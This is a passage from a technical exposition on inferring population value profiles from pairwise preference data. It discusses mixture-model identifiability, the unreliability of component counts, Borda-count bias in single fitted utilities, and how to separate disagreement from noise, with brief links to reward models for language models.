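If the fractions are 0.6, 0.75 and 0.5, the first three shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, and 0.05 of the stick remains. If the breaking never stops, the model is a Dirichlet process mixture, which has infinitely many profiles. Dubey and colleagues cap the number of profiles at $K$. The shares then sum to one only if the last profile gets the rest of the stick, which is the usual convention.

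The parameter $\alpha$, the concentration, controls how quickly the stick runs out. With $\alpha=1$, every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so on average each break takes half of what remains. The expected shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. (The largest share averages about 0.62, because the first piece is not always the biggest.)

The prior also implies how many profiles a set of answers will use. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, give the probability of every possible grouping of the data. Under it, any two comparisons share a profile with probability $1/(1+\alpha)$, and comparison number $i$ brings in a new profile with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+i-1)$. With $\alpha=1$ these chances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and over 100 comparisons they add up to 5.2. Without a cap, the expected numbers are:

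| Concentration $\alpha$ | 20 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 15.7 | 27.0 |

The number of profiles grows slowly with the data. Dubey and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as another unknown with its own prior, so the answers can raise or lower its estimate.

The Dirichlet distribution in step 2 has its own setting, $\beta$, which controls how unequal the weights tend to be. If $\beta$ is 1 for each of the city's four objectives, all sets of weights are equally likely, and about 11% of profiles give some objective a weight of at least 0.7, as the economy profile does for cost. If $\beta$ is 5, only about one profile in 17,000 does. A large $\beta$ therefore gives strong priorities a low probability before anyone has answered a question.

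### From the answers back to the profiles

Since the label is hidden, the model adds up the ways in which each answer could have come about. For a set of $N$ answers, the likelihood is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,p_{ik},$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probit probability that someone with profile $k$ would give answer $i$. For the city's two profiles, with weighted sums and $\sigma=1$, an answer in favour of P over R has probability $0.6\times0.92+0.4\times0.13$, or 60%.

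The same sum shows how probable each label is. The economy profile contributes 55 percentage points of that 60%, so an answer in favour of P has a 91% chance of carrying the economy label. An answer in favour of R has a 12% chance of carrying it. When the weights are also unknown, each answer mostly influences the weights of the profiles that probably produced it.

The exact posterior has no convenient formula, so Dubey and colleagues use variational inference. They choose a simpler family of distributions and adjust its settings to match the exact posterior as closely as possible. Each fit takes 500 small adjustments, and the method refits the model in every round of testing and questioning.

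The simplification gives every unknown its own independent distribution, but the unknowns are linked. For example, an economy profile with a share of 0.6 would explain why 60% of answers favour P over R, but so would a milder profile with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and a share of 0.81, so milder weights require a larger share. Independent distributions can't represent that link. Approximations of this kind usually understate the uncertainty, so a narrow range around a profile's weights is weaker evidence than it looks.

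### Whether the number of profiles means anything

A fitted model may have three profiles with sizeable shares even if the city does not have three kinds of resident. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, show why the count is unreliable. They fitted a Dirichlet process mixture to simulated data from four groups and typically found the four groups plus a few tiny extra ones. They also proved that, even if the data come from a fixed number of groups, the posterior probability of that number does not approach 1 as the data grow.

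The cause is that the prior does little to discourage splitting off a single answer. If 100 answers fall into exactly two groups and $\alpha=1$, the prior gives a 20% chance to a 99–1 split and only 8% to all the splits from 60–40 to 50–50 combined.

Suppose every resident has the economy profile, and of 100 answers to questions like P versus R, 92 favour P and 8 favour R. Before the model considers what an answer says, the odds that the answer has a profile to itself are 1 to 99. A new profile, with all sets of weights equally likely, would favour P about 62% of the time. The odds of a separate profile are therefore about 0.7% for each answer favouring P and about 5% for each answer favouring R. Over all 100 answers, these add up to roughly one stray profile. With 1,000 answers, the odds for each are a tenth as large but there are ten times as many answers, so the total is still about one.

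The failure can be worse than one stray group. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, took data from a single bell curve and found that the posterior probability of there being only one group goes to zero. According to *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), it is still unclear in general whether the posterior settles on a wrong number of groups or the number keeps growing.

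Miller and Harrison's theorem does not apply word for word to Dubey's model. It assumes that all observations come from the same distribution, whereas here the questions vary. It also assumes a fixed $\alpha$ and no cap. But relaxing the last two conditions offers less protection than one might hope:

- **A prior on $\alpha$.** Ascolani and colleagues prove that learning $\alpha$ from the data can restore the correct count, because $\alpha$ then shrinks towards zero. Their general result requires groups whose data never overlap. Value profiles always overlap, since under the probit model either answer is possible with any profile.
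- **A cap.** Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, prove that several capped versions of these mixtures also fail to recover the number of groups when the cap is higher than the true number. Under certain conditions, however, the shares of the superfluous groups shrink to nothing.

Analysts can also put a prior on the number of profiles. If the rest of the model is exactly right, the posterior converges to the true number. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that this fails when the model is even slightly wrong. The posterior probability of any particular number of profiles then goes to zero as the data grow, because the model keeps adding profiles to compensate for the error.

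Careless answers alone can cause such a misfit. Suppose that everyone in the city has the economy profile but one answer in ten is a random click. Residents then choose Q over P 5.5% of the time, R over P 12.1% and Q over R 16.6%. A model with no random clicks but a 5% share for an environment profile gives nearly the same figures, 5.5%, 11.8% and 16.9%, so the method could easily report an environmental minority that doesn't exist.

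The usual remedy is to ignore profiles with very small shares. Alamichel and colleagues extend a more careful procedure, which merges near-duplicates and removes negligible groups, and prove that it recovers the right number of groups as the data grow. With 100 answers, somebody still has to decide what counts as negligible. A profile with a 4% share might come from careless clicking, or from wheelchair users with good reasons for their unusual priorities. The city should find out who gave those answers before deleting the profile.

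The mixture still has uses. Miller and Harrison blame the failure on misuse, since these models are very good at estimating the overall distribution of the data. A stray profile with a share of 1% also has little effect on an average over all the profiles. The problem arises when someone treats the profiles as a count of the groups that actually exist. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) contrasts cases where asking for the true number of groups is meaningless with recordings from several neurons, where a true number certainly exists. Residents' values may be more like the first kind of case.

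### What gets the label

Dubey's model draws a new label for each comparison, so a resident can answer one question with the economy profile and the next with the environment profile. The model does not include who gave each answer, so 100 answers from one resident have the same effect as one answer from each of 100 residents.

If the label belongs to the person, the sum and the product change places:

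$$\prod_{j}\;\sum_{k}\eta_k\prod_{i\in A_j}p_{ik},$$

where $A_j$ is the set of answers from person $j$. All of a person's answers must now come from the same profile, so they build up evidence about that person. After a resident has preferred P in three separate questions like P versus R, the chance that this resident has the economy profile is 99.8%, and the next such answer will favour P with probability 92%. With a label per comparison, the prediction stays at 60%, the same as for a stranger.

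#### One profile per person

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues put every person in exactly one group and give each group one set of weights. They judge the result with two measures. Representativeness is the average proportion of a person's choices that their group's weights predict correctly. Conciseness is how often the weights of the two most similar groups predict different choices.

Suppose 60% of residents have the economy profile, the rest have the environment profile, and everyone compares all three pairs of plans. A single group with economy weights has an expected representativeness of 59%. Two groups with the correct weights raise it to 93%, and their conciseness is 1 because the two profiles disagree about every pair. If the analyst splits the economy group into two groups with identical weights, representativeness stays at 93% but conciseness drops to 0. The researchers therefore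 look for groups with a high ratio of conciseness to the share of choices predicted incorrectly.

The algorithm alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best fit their answers and adjusting the weights to fit each group's current members and make the two most similar groups more distinct. This can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so an outer loop keeps a collection of solutions and occasionally alters one at random, for example by dissolving a group or creating a new one.

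The number of groups, and so of value systems, was partly the researchers' choice. In the Swiss train survey, they set the maximum at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 12, and the algorithm used every available group each time. They attribute this to the assignment step, which favours representativeness over conciseness. The ratio between the two was highest with two groups, but the researchers preferred three because two groups predicted choices hardly better than one (81.5% against 80.7%), while three reached 84.5%.

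Representativeness is also an average, so it can hide poor predictions for a minority. If a model predicts 95% of the choices of 90 people and 35% of the choices of the other ten, which is worse than random guessing, its representativeness is 89%.

Assigning everyone to exactly one group also hides uncertainty about borderline cases. In *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026) preserve this uncertainty by calculating the probability that any two people belong to the same group. They use a Dirichlet process mixture with a group label for each person. The expected number of groups therefore grows with the number of people, so asking the same 100 residents more questions doesn't raise it.

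In their simulations, this model recovered the number of groups well compared with a mixture of fixed size. A full ranking gives much more information about a person than one comparison does. A new group with a random typical ranking has only a 1 in 120 chance of producing a given ranking of five items, so the model usually assigns the person to an existing group that fits reasonably well. But for a single comparison, a new profile has a fair chance of producing either answer.

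Assigning each person to a type requires several answers from that person. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, reduce the noise in these answers by scoring each item as the number of times a person preferred it minus the number of times they rejected it. With 100 items, this turns 4,950 possible comparisons into 100 numbers per person, which are much easier to cluster. They prove that their method places most people correctly if there are enough comparisons, but the constants in the theorem are so large that, for two types, 1,000 residents and 100 plans, it would require more comparisons per resident than there are pairs of plans. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee at that scale, though the method may still work well in practice.

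#### Blends, persistence and context

In *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from pairwise comparisons*, Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015) give each person their own blend of shared profiles. One resident might answer with the economy profile 80% of the time and another 40% of the time. For each comparison, the model draws a label from that person's blend. If everyone has the same blend, each comparison has its own label, drawn with shares common to all, as in Dubey's model. If every blend consists of a single profile, each person has one label for all their comparisons.

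Ding and colleagues adapt their method from topic models, which treat a document as a blend of topics and each word as a draw from one of them. They treat each person as a document and each comparison as a word. The method works if every profile has a pair of items on which it strongly favours one item and all the other profiles strongly favour the second. P versus Q is such a pair for the city, since the economy profile favours P more than 99% of the time and the environment profile favours it less than 1% of the time. They show that such pairs almost always exist when there are many items and few profiles. The method needs many people, but only a few comparisons from each.

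Labels can also persist from one comparison to the next. In some of their simulations, Dubey and colleagues let the simulated person keep the current profile with probability $\rho$ and otherwise draw a new one according to the shares. They give the average run within one profile as $1/(1-\rho)$, or five comparisons for $\rho=0.8$. The true average is longer, because the new draw can pick the same profile again. For $\rho=0.8$, it is 8.3 comparisons for a profile with a share of 0.4 and 6.7 for one with a share of 0.25. They hold that real people also stay in one profile for a while, but the model they fit ignores the order of the answers, so it can't use the last answer to predict the next label.

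Finally, something observable might explain the label, such as whether a resident is answering as a commuter or as a parent. The shares in the formula would then depend on the context. Dubey and colleagues describe their profiles as context-aware, but their formula has no term for context. The Swiss survey recorded each traveller's income, access to a car and reasons for travelling, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared these facts with the groups only after fitting the groups. The facts also stayed the same across each traveller's nine choices, so the survey can't show whether anyone's priorities change between a business trip and a holiday.

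The table shows how much these assumptions matter. In every row, 60% of all answers favour P over R. The last column gives the chance that a resident asked two such questions favours P once and R once.

| What determines the profile | Case | Chance of two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| A new draw for each comparison | Any two questions | 48% |
| A personal blend | Half the residents 80% economy, half 40% | 43% |
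| A persistent label, $\rho=0.8$ | Questions ten places apart | 45% |
| A persistent label, $\rho=0.8$ | Consecutive questions | 24% |
| The person | Any two questions | 18% |
| The context | Same context | 18% |
| The context | One economy context, one environment context | 81% |

### A divided city or residents who switch

Dubey and colleagues say that their formulation covers either one decision-maker whose trade-offs depend on context or a population of people with different priorities. This can be true of fitting the answers. If each of 1,000 residents answers one question, every set $A_j$ contains a single answer and the two likelihoods above are identical. We could not tell from those answers whether 600 residents have the economy profile and 400 the environment profile, or every resident switches between the two.

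It stops being correct once people answer more than one question and keep the same priorities. If 100 residents each answer two questions like P versus R, about 48 will give two different answers if they switch priorities at random between questions, and about 18 will if they keep them. That gap is far too large to be due to chance. The city can detect it just by recording who gave each answer. It should also record when and in what role each person answered, so that it can test whether priorities persist over time and whether they depend on context.

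Even when the likelihoods are identical, the two cities face different moral questions. If the council builds P in the divided city, the same 400 residents have to live with a plan they rate 3.6 points below Q, while other people gain. The council owes those 400 a justification, and might also owe them compensation or more weight in the next decision.

In the city of switchers, nobody gains at a neighbour's expense, because the plan suits every resident's priorities on 60% of occasions and fails to on the other 40%. The council then needs to know which priorities residents stand by after thinking it over, and it can ask them. Someone who says "I put cost first when I'm tired, but I don't think I should" has given a reason to discount some of their own answers. The council has no comparable reason to discount the answers of the 400 environmentalists in the divided city.

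If priorities depend on context, a compromise may be unnecessary. Residents who care about delay on workdays and about clean air at weekends could have a different timetable for each. Dubey and colleagues choose an option by averaging over profiles, which would miss this solution.

The shares also mean something different in each case. With a label per comparison, a share is a proportion of answers. Suppose six residents have the economy profile and answer 10 questions each, while four have the environment profile and answer 30 each. The economy profile then accounts for 60% of the residents but only 33% of the answers. For one person who switches between profiles, a share of answers may be a reasonable summary if the questions come at typical moments. For a population, it gives the most influence to whoever answers the most questions. Asking everyone the same number of questions would fix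 this, as would weighting the answers so that each person counts equally.

### Changes in choosing and changes in value

Someone's answers can change even when their values do not. *Context effects* are changes in choice that depend on which other options are on offer. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018) lists three main kinds, which would look like this in the city:

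- **Compromise.** R becomes more attractive when the city presents it between the extremes P and Q.
- **Attraction.** The city adds the plan with scores (6, 9, 4, 5), which P dominates. P looks better beside it and gains support against Q.
- **Similarity.** The city adds a near-copy of P. The copy takes support mainly from P, so Q moves ahead.

A model that attributes every change in the answers to a change in values would produce profiles here that don't reflect residents' values. It might attribute the extra support for R to residents with balanced priorities, when the layout of the questionnaire caused it.

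In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead attribute context effects to how people contrast and evaluate options, and try to recover the stable utilities underneath. Cognitive scientists have models of this process, but they are hard to compute with, so most work on learning preferences uses simpler ones. De Peuter and Kaski co-wrote both this paper and Dubey's, which treats dependence on context as a feature of value rather than of choosing.

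If a resident prefers R only because it stood between P and Q, the analyst should correct for the effect. But if the resident prefers R when thinking as a parent, the correction would erase something the resident cares about.

An experiment can help separate them. The city could ask about the same two plans while varying only the other plans on the page, then keep the page fixed and vary the role in which people answer. Comparisons of two outcomes avoid the three effects in their pure form, since each effect requires a third option. But people may still have outcomes from earlier questions in mind, and a method that chooses its questions one after another determines which outcomes those are.

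Other models learn how the surrounding options influence a choice without identifying the cause. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) extends a standard choice model so that some options can raise or lower the appeal of others. *DeepHalo* (2026) does the same with a neural network and can represent more complicated interactions. Both describe how choices change with the options offered, but these patterns alone don't show which choice the person would stand by.

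A person's choice can depend on the other options even when their values are stable. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a person, Alice, who holds several utilities at the same time. From any set of options, she keeps each one that no other option beats on all her utilities. Suppose her two utilities are those of the economy and environment profiles. If she is offered Q and the plan with scores (6, 9, 4, 5), she keeps both because each is better under one profile. If the city then adds P, she drops the (6, 9, 4, 5) plan because P is better under both. A model with hidden labels would have to treat her as switching profiles, although her values have not changed.

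### A few types or a continuum

People may not fall into types. For example, a resident with weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) is halfway between the two profiles and prefers P to R 56% of the time. The model predicts 92% if the analyst assigns this resident to the economy profile and 13% if the analyst chooses the environment profile. If a city has many such residents, two profiles will fit the people at the ends of the range but not those in the middle.

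In *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025) give each person a separate preference function instead of using types. This would normally require a great many answers from everyone. To reduce the number, they assume that a few hidden features of the items explain most of the variation in everybody's scores, so the table of people's scores for the items has approximately low rank. Each person's answers then help to estimate the features, which improves the estimates for everyone else. The method also gives a margin of uncertainty for each person's ranking.

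The weighted sum already has this structure. Each resident's scores for the plans combine the same four objectives, so the table has rank at most four, however many residents there are. Using a few value profiles is the special case in which many residents share the same weights. The city could therefore let residents' weights all differ and still pool their answers, for example by assuming that the weights vary around a common average.

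The main argument for types is that they need few parameters. Three profiles with four objectives have nine free weights and two free shares, while separate weights for 1,000 residents make 3,000 unknowns, even if pooling makes them easier to estimate. A council can also discuss three profiles one by one. These are good reasons to use types as a summary, even when values vary continuously across the population, as long as nobody takes the summary as evidence that three kinds of people exist.

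The same choice arises in training language models. Developers often use people's comparisons between pairs of responses to train a reward model, which scores the language model's responses. A single reward model blends everyone's preferences, just as a single utility function does. Fan and colleagues say their framework extends to low-rank reward models, which would let scores differ from person to person. Other researchers represent each user by an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns from that user's behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead keep explicit weights on named values, but they acknowledge their method needs more data from each new person.

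## When pairwise answers cannot reveal the profiles

A fitting procedure always returns some set of profiles, whether or not the answers determine them. More answers reduce sampling error, but they don't help distinguish two populations that would answer every question in the same proportions. A model is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its unknowns exactly. With pairwise answers, this means only one set of profiles and shares fits the exact percentage for every pair, apart from the order in which the profiles are listed.

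### Two towns with the same answers

Suppose the residents of two towns rank three options, a, b and c, and always answer according to their ranking.

| Town | Half the residents rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| Easton | a, b, c | c, b, a |
| Weston | b, a, c | c, a, b |

Every pair splits 50–50 in both towns, so no number of anonymous pairwise answers can show which town they came from. Yet the natural compromise in Easton is b, which is everyone's second choice, while a and c are each the last choice of half the town. In Weston it is a.

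Two answers from the same person can tell the two towns apart. Half of Easton's residents prefer a to b and b to c, while nobody in Weston holds both preferences. If 20 randomly chosen Easton residents answer both questions, the chance that none of them reports both preferences is about one in a million.

This works only if people keep the same ranking from one answer to the next. In Dubey's model, each answer comes from a separately drawn profile, so the combination would occur 25% of the time in both towns, and recording who answered would not help. Residents would have to rank all three options at once, using a single profile.

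*Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares a town like Easton with one where all six rankings are equally common. Every pair again splits 50–50 in both towns, although only the first has two opposing camps. Asking people for their favourite among all three options distinguishes the towns, because nobody in Easton picks b. Larger questions can also fail, because for any size $k$ the paper constructs two populations whose favourites match in every set of up to $k$ options and differ only in larger sets.

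A four-option example in *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what such questions can miss. In one population, half the people rank A, B, C, D and half rank B, A, D, C. In another, half rank A, B, D, C and half rank B, A, C, D. Any given ranking of three options is as common in one population as in the other, and so is each favourite among all four. The populations differ only in how people's preferences between A and B are combined with their preferences between C and D. Asking each person about both pairs reveals the difference.

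### What the theorems guarantee

Real answers are noisy, which can help here because percentages between 0 and 100 indicate how strong preferences are. The standard theorems use the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the probit model. Each item $i$ has a positive score $s_i$, and a person prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, studied two groups, each with its own scores and an unknown share. They proved that with at least five items, the exact percentages for all pairs determine both sets of scores and the shares, except in a set of cases of measure zero. Statisticians call this generic identifiability. Measure zero means that scores and shares picked at random have no chance of being an exception, just as a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on a given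 line.

The theorem needs five items because four give fewer percentages than unknowns. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ percentages, one for each pair. Only the ratios of scores matter, so each of the two groups has $n-1$ unknown scores. The share adds one more unknown, for a total of $2n-1$. Four items give 6 percentages for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 for 9.

A system with enough equations can still have several solutions, so Zhang and colleagues used computer algebra to check one numerical example with five items. They showed that it has exactly two solutions, the true one and the same one with the group labels swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this result from one suitable example to almost all cases.

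The exceptions matter in practice. If two equal groups have exactly opposite preferences, every pair splits 50–50 however many items there are, as it would if nobody had a preference. Exact opposition and exactly equal shares are infinitely unlikely, but groups can come close to both. Suppose the shares are 51% and 49%, and each group prefers its own side 92% of the time. The pair then splits 50.8 to 49.2, and detecting the difference from an even split at two standard errors would take about 14,000 answers to that one question.

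Rankings allow stronger guarantees, because all the choices in one ranking come from the same group. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use them to teach robots from anonymous people with different priorities. Their answer model, Plackett–Luce, extends Bradley–Terry. A person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. Building on a 2016 theorem by Zhao, Piech and Xia, they show that rankings of $K$ items generically identify up to

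$$\left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2}\right\rfloor!$$

groups. That is two groups for six items, six for eight and 24 for ten. The formula gives a number that is certainly safe, not the maximum. Zhang and colleagues show that rankings of four items are enough for two groups.

### More than two groups

No comparable theorem covers anonymous pairs from three or more groups. Zhang and colleagues left that case to future work, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (September 2026), still describes many questions about these mixtures as open. The counting argument gives a minimum of $2k+1$ items for $k$ groups, so seven for three groups and nine for four, but that many may not be enough.

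Even much richer answers can fail. Dhawan, Mao and Pananjady (2023), in *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences*, study people who report by how much they prefer one item to another, and they discuss how identifiability can break down beyond two groups. A small example shows the problem. Two more towns, Norton and Sutton, each have three equally large groups, with these utilities for a, b and c:

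| Town | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton | 1, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Sutton | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |

In both towns, the three groups prefer a to b by 0, 1 and 2 points, b to c by 0, 1 and 2, and a to c by 1, 2 and 3. Anonymous reports of these gaps are therefore identical in the two towns, even without noise. Anonymous choices are also identical under any answer model that depends only on the gap.

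Li and colleagues tested how much the length of a ranking matters. They gave each simulated response a separate score for each group, trained a small language model on the rankings, and checked whether it assigned new rankings to the right group. With pairs, it did no better than random guessing for three or four groups, while longer rankings let it recover the groups. This is partly because it is hard to tell which group gave a single pairwise answer, even if the groups are known. If three groups have unrelated preferences, someone who knew those preferences perfectly would still assign only about 58% of answers to the right group. But the model did no better than the 33% expected from guessing, so it had also failed to learn the groups.

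An algorithm can also miss profiles that the data do determine. Dhawan and colleagues analysed a common procedure that alternates between estimating which group gave each answer and re-estimating the groups. They proved that, for two exactly opposite groups whose members report noisy gaps, the procedure converges to a good estimate if it starts close enough to the truth. In simulations with 50 items and 1,000 comparisons, it generally failed from random starting points. Dubey and colleagues use a different fitting procedure, but it can also be run from many starting points to check whether the same profiles come back.

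*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports simulations with a range of Bradley–Terry mixtures. The fits recovered the true groups in most settings, but failed when there were many groups with highly correlated scores or when noise dominated. Correlated scores are likely in a city, since residents who disagree about cost and emissions may still agree about most plans.

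### Whether known objectives help

In the theorems for pairs, every item has its own score in every group. Value profiles are more restrictive, because a few weights determine the utility of every outcome. With $L$ objectives, $K$ profiles have $KL-1$ unknown weights and shares, however many outcomes people compare. The city has 7 unknowns for two profiles and 11 for three. By the counting argument, three or four profiles need at least six different outcomes, whereas with separate scores for every item, three groups need at least seven and four need at least nine.

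For the weighted sum with probit noise, exact percentages would in fact determine any finite number of profiles, provided the questions cover a continuous range of outcomes. To see why, take some change to a plan, such as a lower cost with higher emissions, and let $s$ be its size. If the change raises utility under profile $k$ by $t_k$ per unit, the proportion of answers in favour of it is

$$\sum_k \eta_k\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s\,t_k}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

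Each profile contributes an S-shaped curve with its own steepness. Expanding $\Phi$ as a power series shows that the total curve determines $\sum_k\eta_k t_k^m$ for every odd $m$. These sums determine the shares and the values $t_k$, unless two profiles react in exactly opposite ways. Because weights are non-negative, no two profiles can be opposites for every kind of change. Repeating the argument with other changes recovers the weights.

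This is reassuring in theory, but it relies on tiny differences between curves. If half the answers follow a curve of steepness 1 and half a curve of steepness 2, the combined curve stays within 1.7 percentage points of a single curve of steepness 1.4. A few careless answers could easily hide or imitate that difference. The argument doesn't cover the Chebyshev utility. It also doesn't help with a fixed short list, because three plans give only three percentages for the city's seven unknowns.

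Assuming a particular utility formula can also rule out one of the explanations that fit the answers. Let a, b and c in Easton and Weston be plans P, R and Q. With weighted sums, the economy profile ranks P, R, Q and the environment profile ranks Q, R, P, which is Easton's pattern. Weston's pattern is impossible with weighted sums, because none makes R the single best plan. It is possible with the Chebyshev utility, where weights of (0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15) produce the ranking R, P, Q and weights of (0.20, 0.24, 0.45, 0.11) produce Q, P, R. An analyst who assumes weighted sums will therefore conclude that the residents are like Easton's and recommend a compromise on R, even if they are like Weston's and P is everyone's second choice.

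Ouaguenouni and colleagues describe a safer assumption of this kind. They assume that the options lie on a known line, such as from low to high spending, and that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Pairwise percentages are then enough to calculate the measures of disagreement they study. The city could check that assumption with a few full rankings.

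### What a single utility learns instead

When the profiles cannot be learned, one can still fit a single utility to comparisons from people whose utilities may differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this utility ranks the options by Borda count, an option's average chance of being preferred to the others, and generally does not represent the average utility. Their result assumes a Bradley–Terry model that can give each option any utility, fitted to unlimited comparisons in which every pair is equally common.

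The best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins match its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the option with the most wins gets the highest score. How strongly people feel affects the scores only by changing how often they choose an option.

One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10 points. Showing it raises average utility by 1.2 points, but the fitted utility ranks showing it below leaving it out because most users' answers favor leaving it out.

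The Borda count need not follow the majority either. Suppose 50% of people rank a, b, c, 49% rank b, c, a and 1% rank a, c, b. A 51% majority prefers a to both b and c. But b wins 74% of its comparisons on average because it almost always beats c, so the fitted utility ranks b first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give conditions under which the fitted ranking does match average utility. Broadly, disagreement must affect every option independently and to the same degree. The city's profiles violate this condition because R has the same utility in every profile, while P's utility varies widely.

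The Borda count also depends on which pairs people see. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) constructed a case with three options, A, B and C, in which showing C in 4% of the slots instead of 2% changes the winner from A to B. They also estimated utilities for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and calculated the rankings that different mixes of comparisons would produce. The ranking could change with the mix for 306 questions, and the top answer changed for 136. This is a particular risk for methods that choose questions as they go, because those choices can influence the result even with unlimited answers.

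Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two options and two types of people, no method can always learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous pairwise answers. Suppose, as in the city example, that 60% of residents prefer P to R by 2 points and 40% prefer R by 1.6. P wins 60.4% of the answers, and the average gap is 0.56 in favour of P. If instead 65.6% prefer P by 2 points and 34.4% prefer R by 5, P still wins 60.4% of the answers, but the average gap is 0.4 in favour of R.

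The impossibility result is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' theorem because it covers every possible population, while the theorem assumes two Bradley–Terry groups and at least five items, and excludes exceptional cases. An analyst who relies on the theorem has to trust those assumptions.

A second answer from the same person again helps. If the city's residents keep their profiles, a resident asked twice picks P over R both times with probability 51.6%. If everyone had the same 60.4% chance of choosing P, that probability would be 36.5%. The difference measures how much the chance varies between people, and Shirali and colleagues use it to partly correct the fitted utility. For a full solution, they suggest learning a separate utility for each type of person, where the data allow it, and then averaging.

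### Disagreement, noise and indecision

A 50–50 split can mean that people firmly disagree, that everyone answers erratically, or that nobody has a preference and the form forced them to choose. The right response differs in each case. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which kinds of data separate these explanations without assuming any particular utility function. For each question they define three quantities:

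- The average preference $\mu$ runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for an even split.
- The lasting disagreement $\tau$ is the variance, between people, of each person's own average answer on that scale.
- The undecided share $\alpha$ is the proportion of responses that are really ties, refusals or "can't say".

Anonymous forced choices provably determine only $\mu$. Every combination with $\alpha\le 1-|\mu|$ and $\tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$ fits the answers equally well. If 60% of answers favour P, then $\mu$ is 0.2, but the undecided share $\alpha$ could be anything from 0 to 80%, and lasting disagreement $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 0.96. This ambiguity remains even if undecided people choose by tossing a fair coin. If they tend to pick the plan on the left, even the estimate of $\mu$ is wrong.

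Asking the same person the same question twice determines $\tau$. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the chance that two different people give different answers, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the chance that one person does so when asked twice. Then

$$D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

For P and R in the city, these chances are 48% and 18% if residents keep their profiles, so $\tau$ is 0.60. If residents draw a new profile for every answer, both chances are 48% and $\tau$ is zero. Offering an "undecided" button determines $\alpha$ directly. Distinguishing all three explanations requires both additions.

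Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data that matched their assumptions. With 512 ordinary answers per question and up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an "undecided" option, only the combination reliably distinguished noise, lasting disagreement and indecision. Their formal guarantee requires far more data, about 9,000 repeated pairs for a single question at 95% confidence and the margins in that simulation. The formula also assumes that the first answer doesn't influence the second. If residents remember their first answers and repeat them to seem consistent, noise will look like lasting disagreement.

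Some comparisons are harder than others, which can also look like a difference in values. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61%. If everyone had the same utility function, the last figure should be at least 84%. It may be lower because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but the figures also fit a population with no noise in its choices, in which 39% of people rank fruit snacks first and most of the others rank KitKat first.

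Sometimes the percentages rule out either differing tastes or difficult comparisons as the only explanation. Suppose 90% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and only 60% prefer A to C. Differing tastes alone can't explain this, because at least 80% of people would have to hold both of the first two preferences, and if their rankings were consistent they would also prefer A to C. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, three equal groups with different rankings can explain the cycle, but a single ranking with some difficult comparisons can't. Si applied a statistical test based on this reasoning to the snack data and to an experiment on the similarity of images. In both, differing tastes alone explained the pooled choices well, though comparison difficulty may also have played a part.

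Excluding a few careless people may not remove the noise either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently people rated items on the same theme. Most were more consistent than chance, but inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no cluster of bad respondents. If a model uses one level of response noise for everyone, some of this variation may therefore appear in its results as differences in values.

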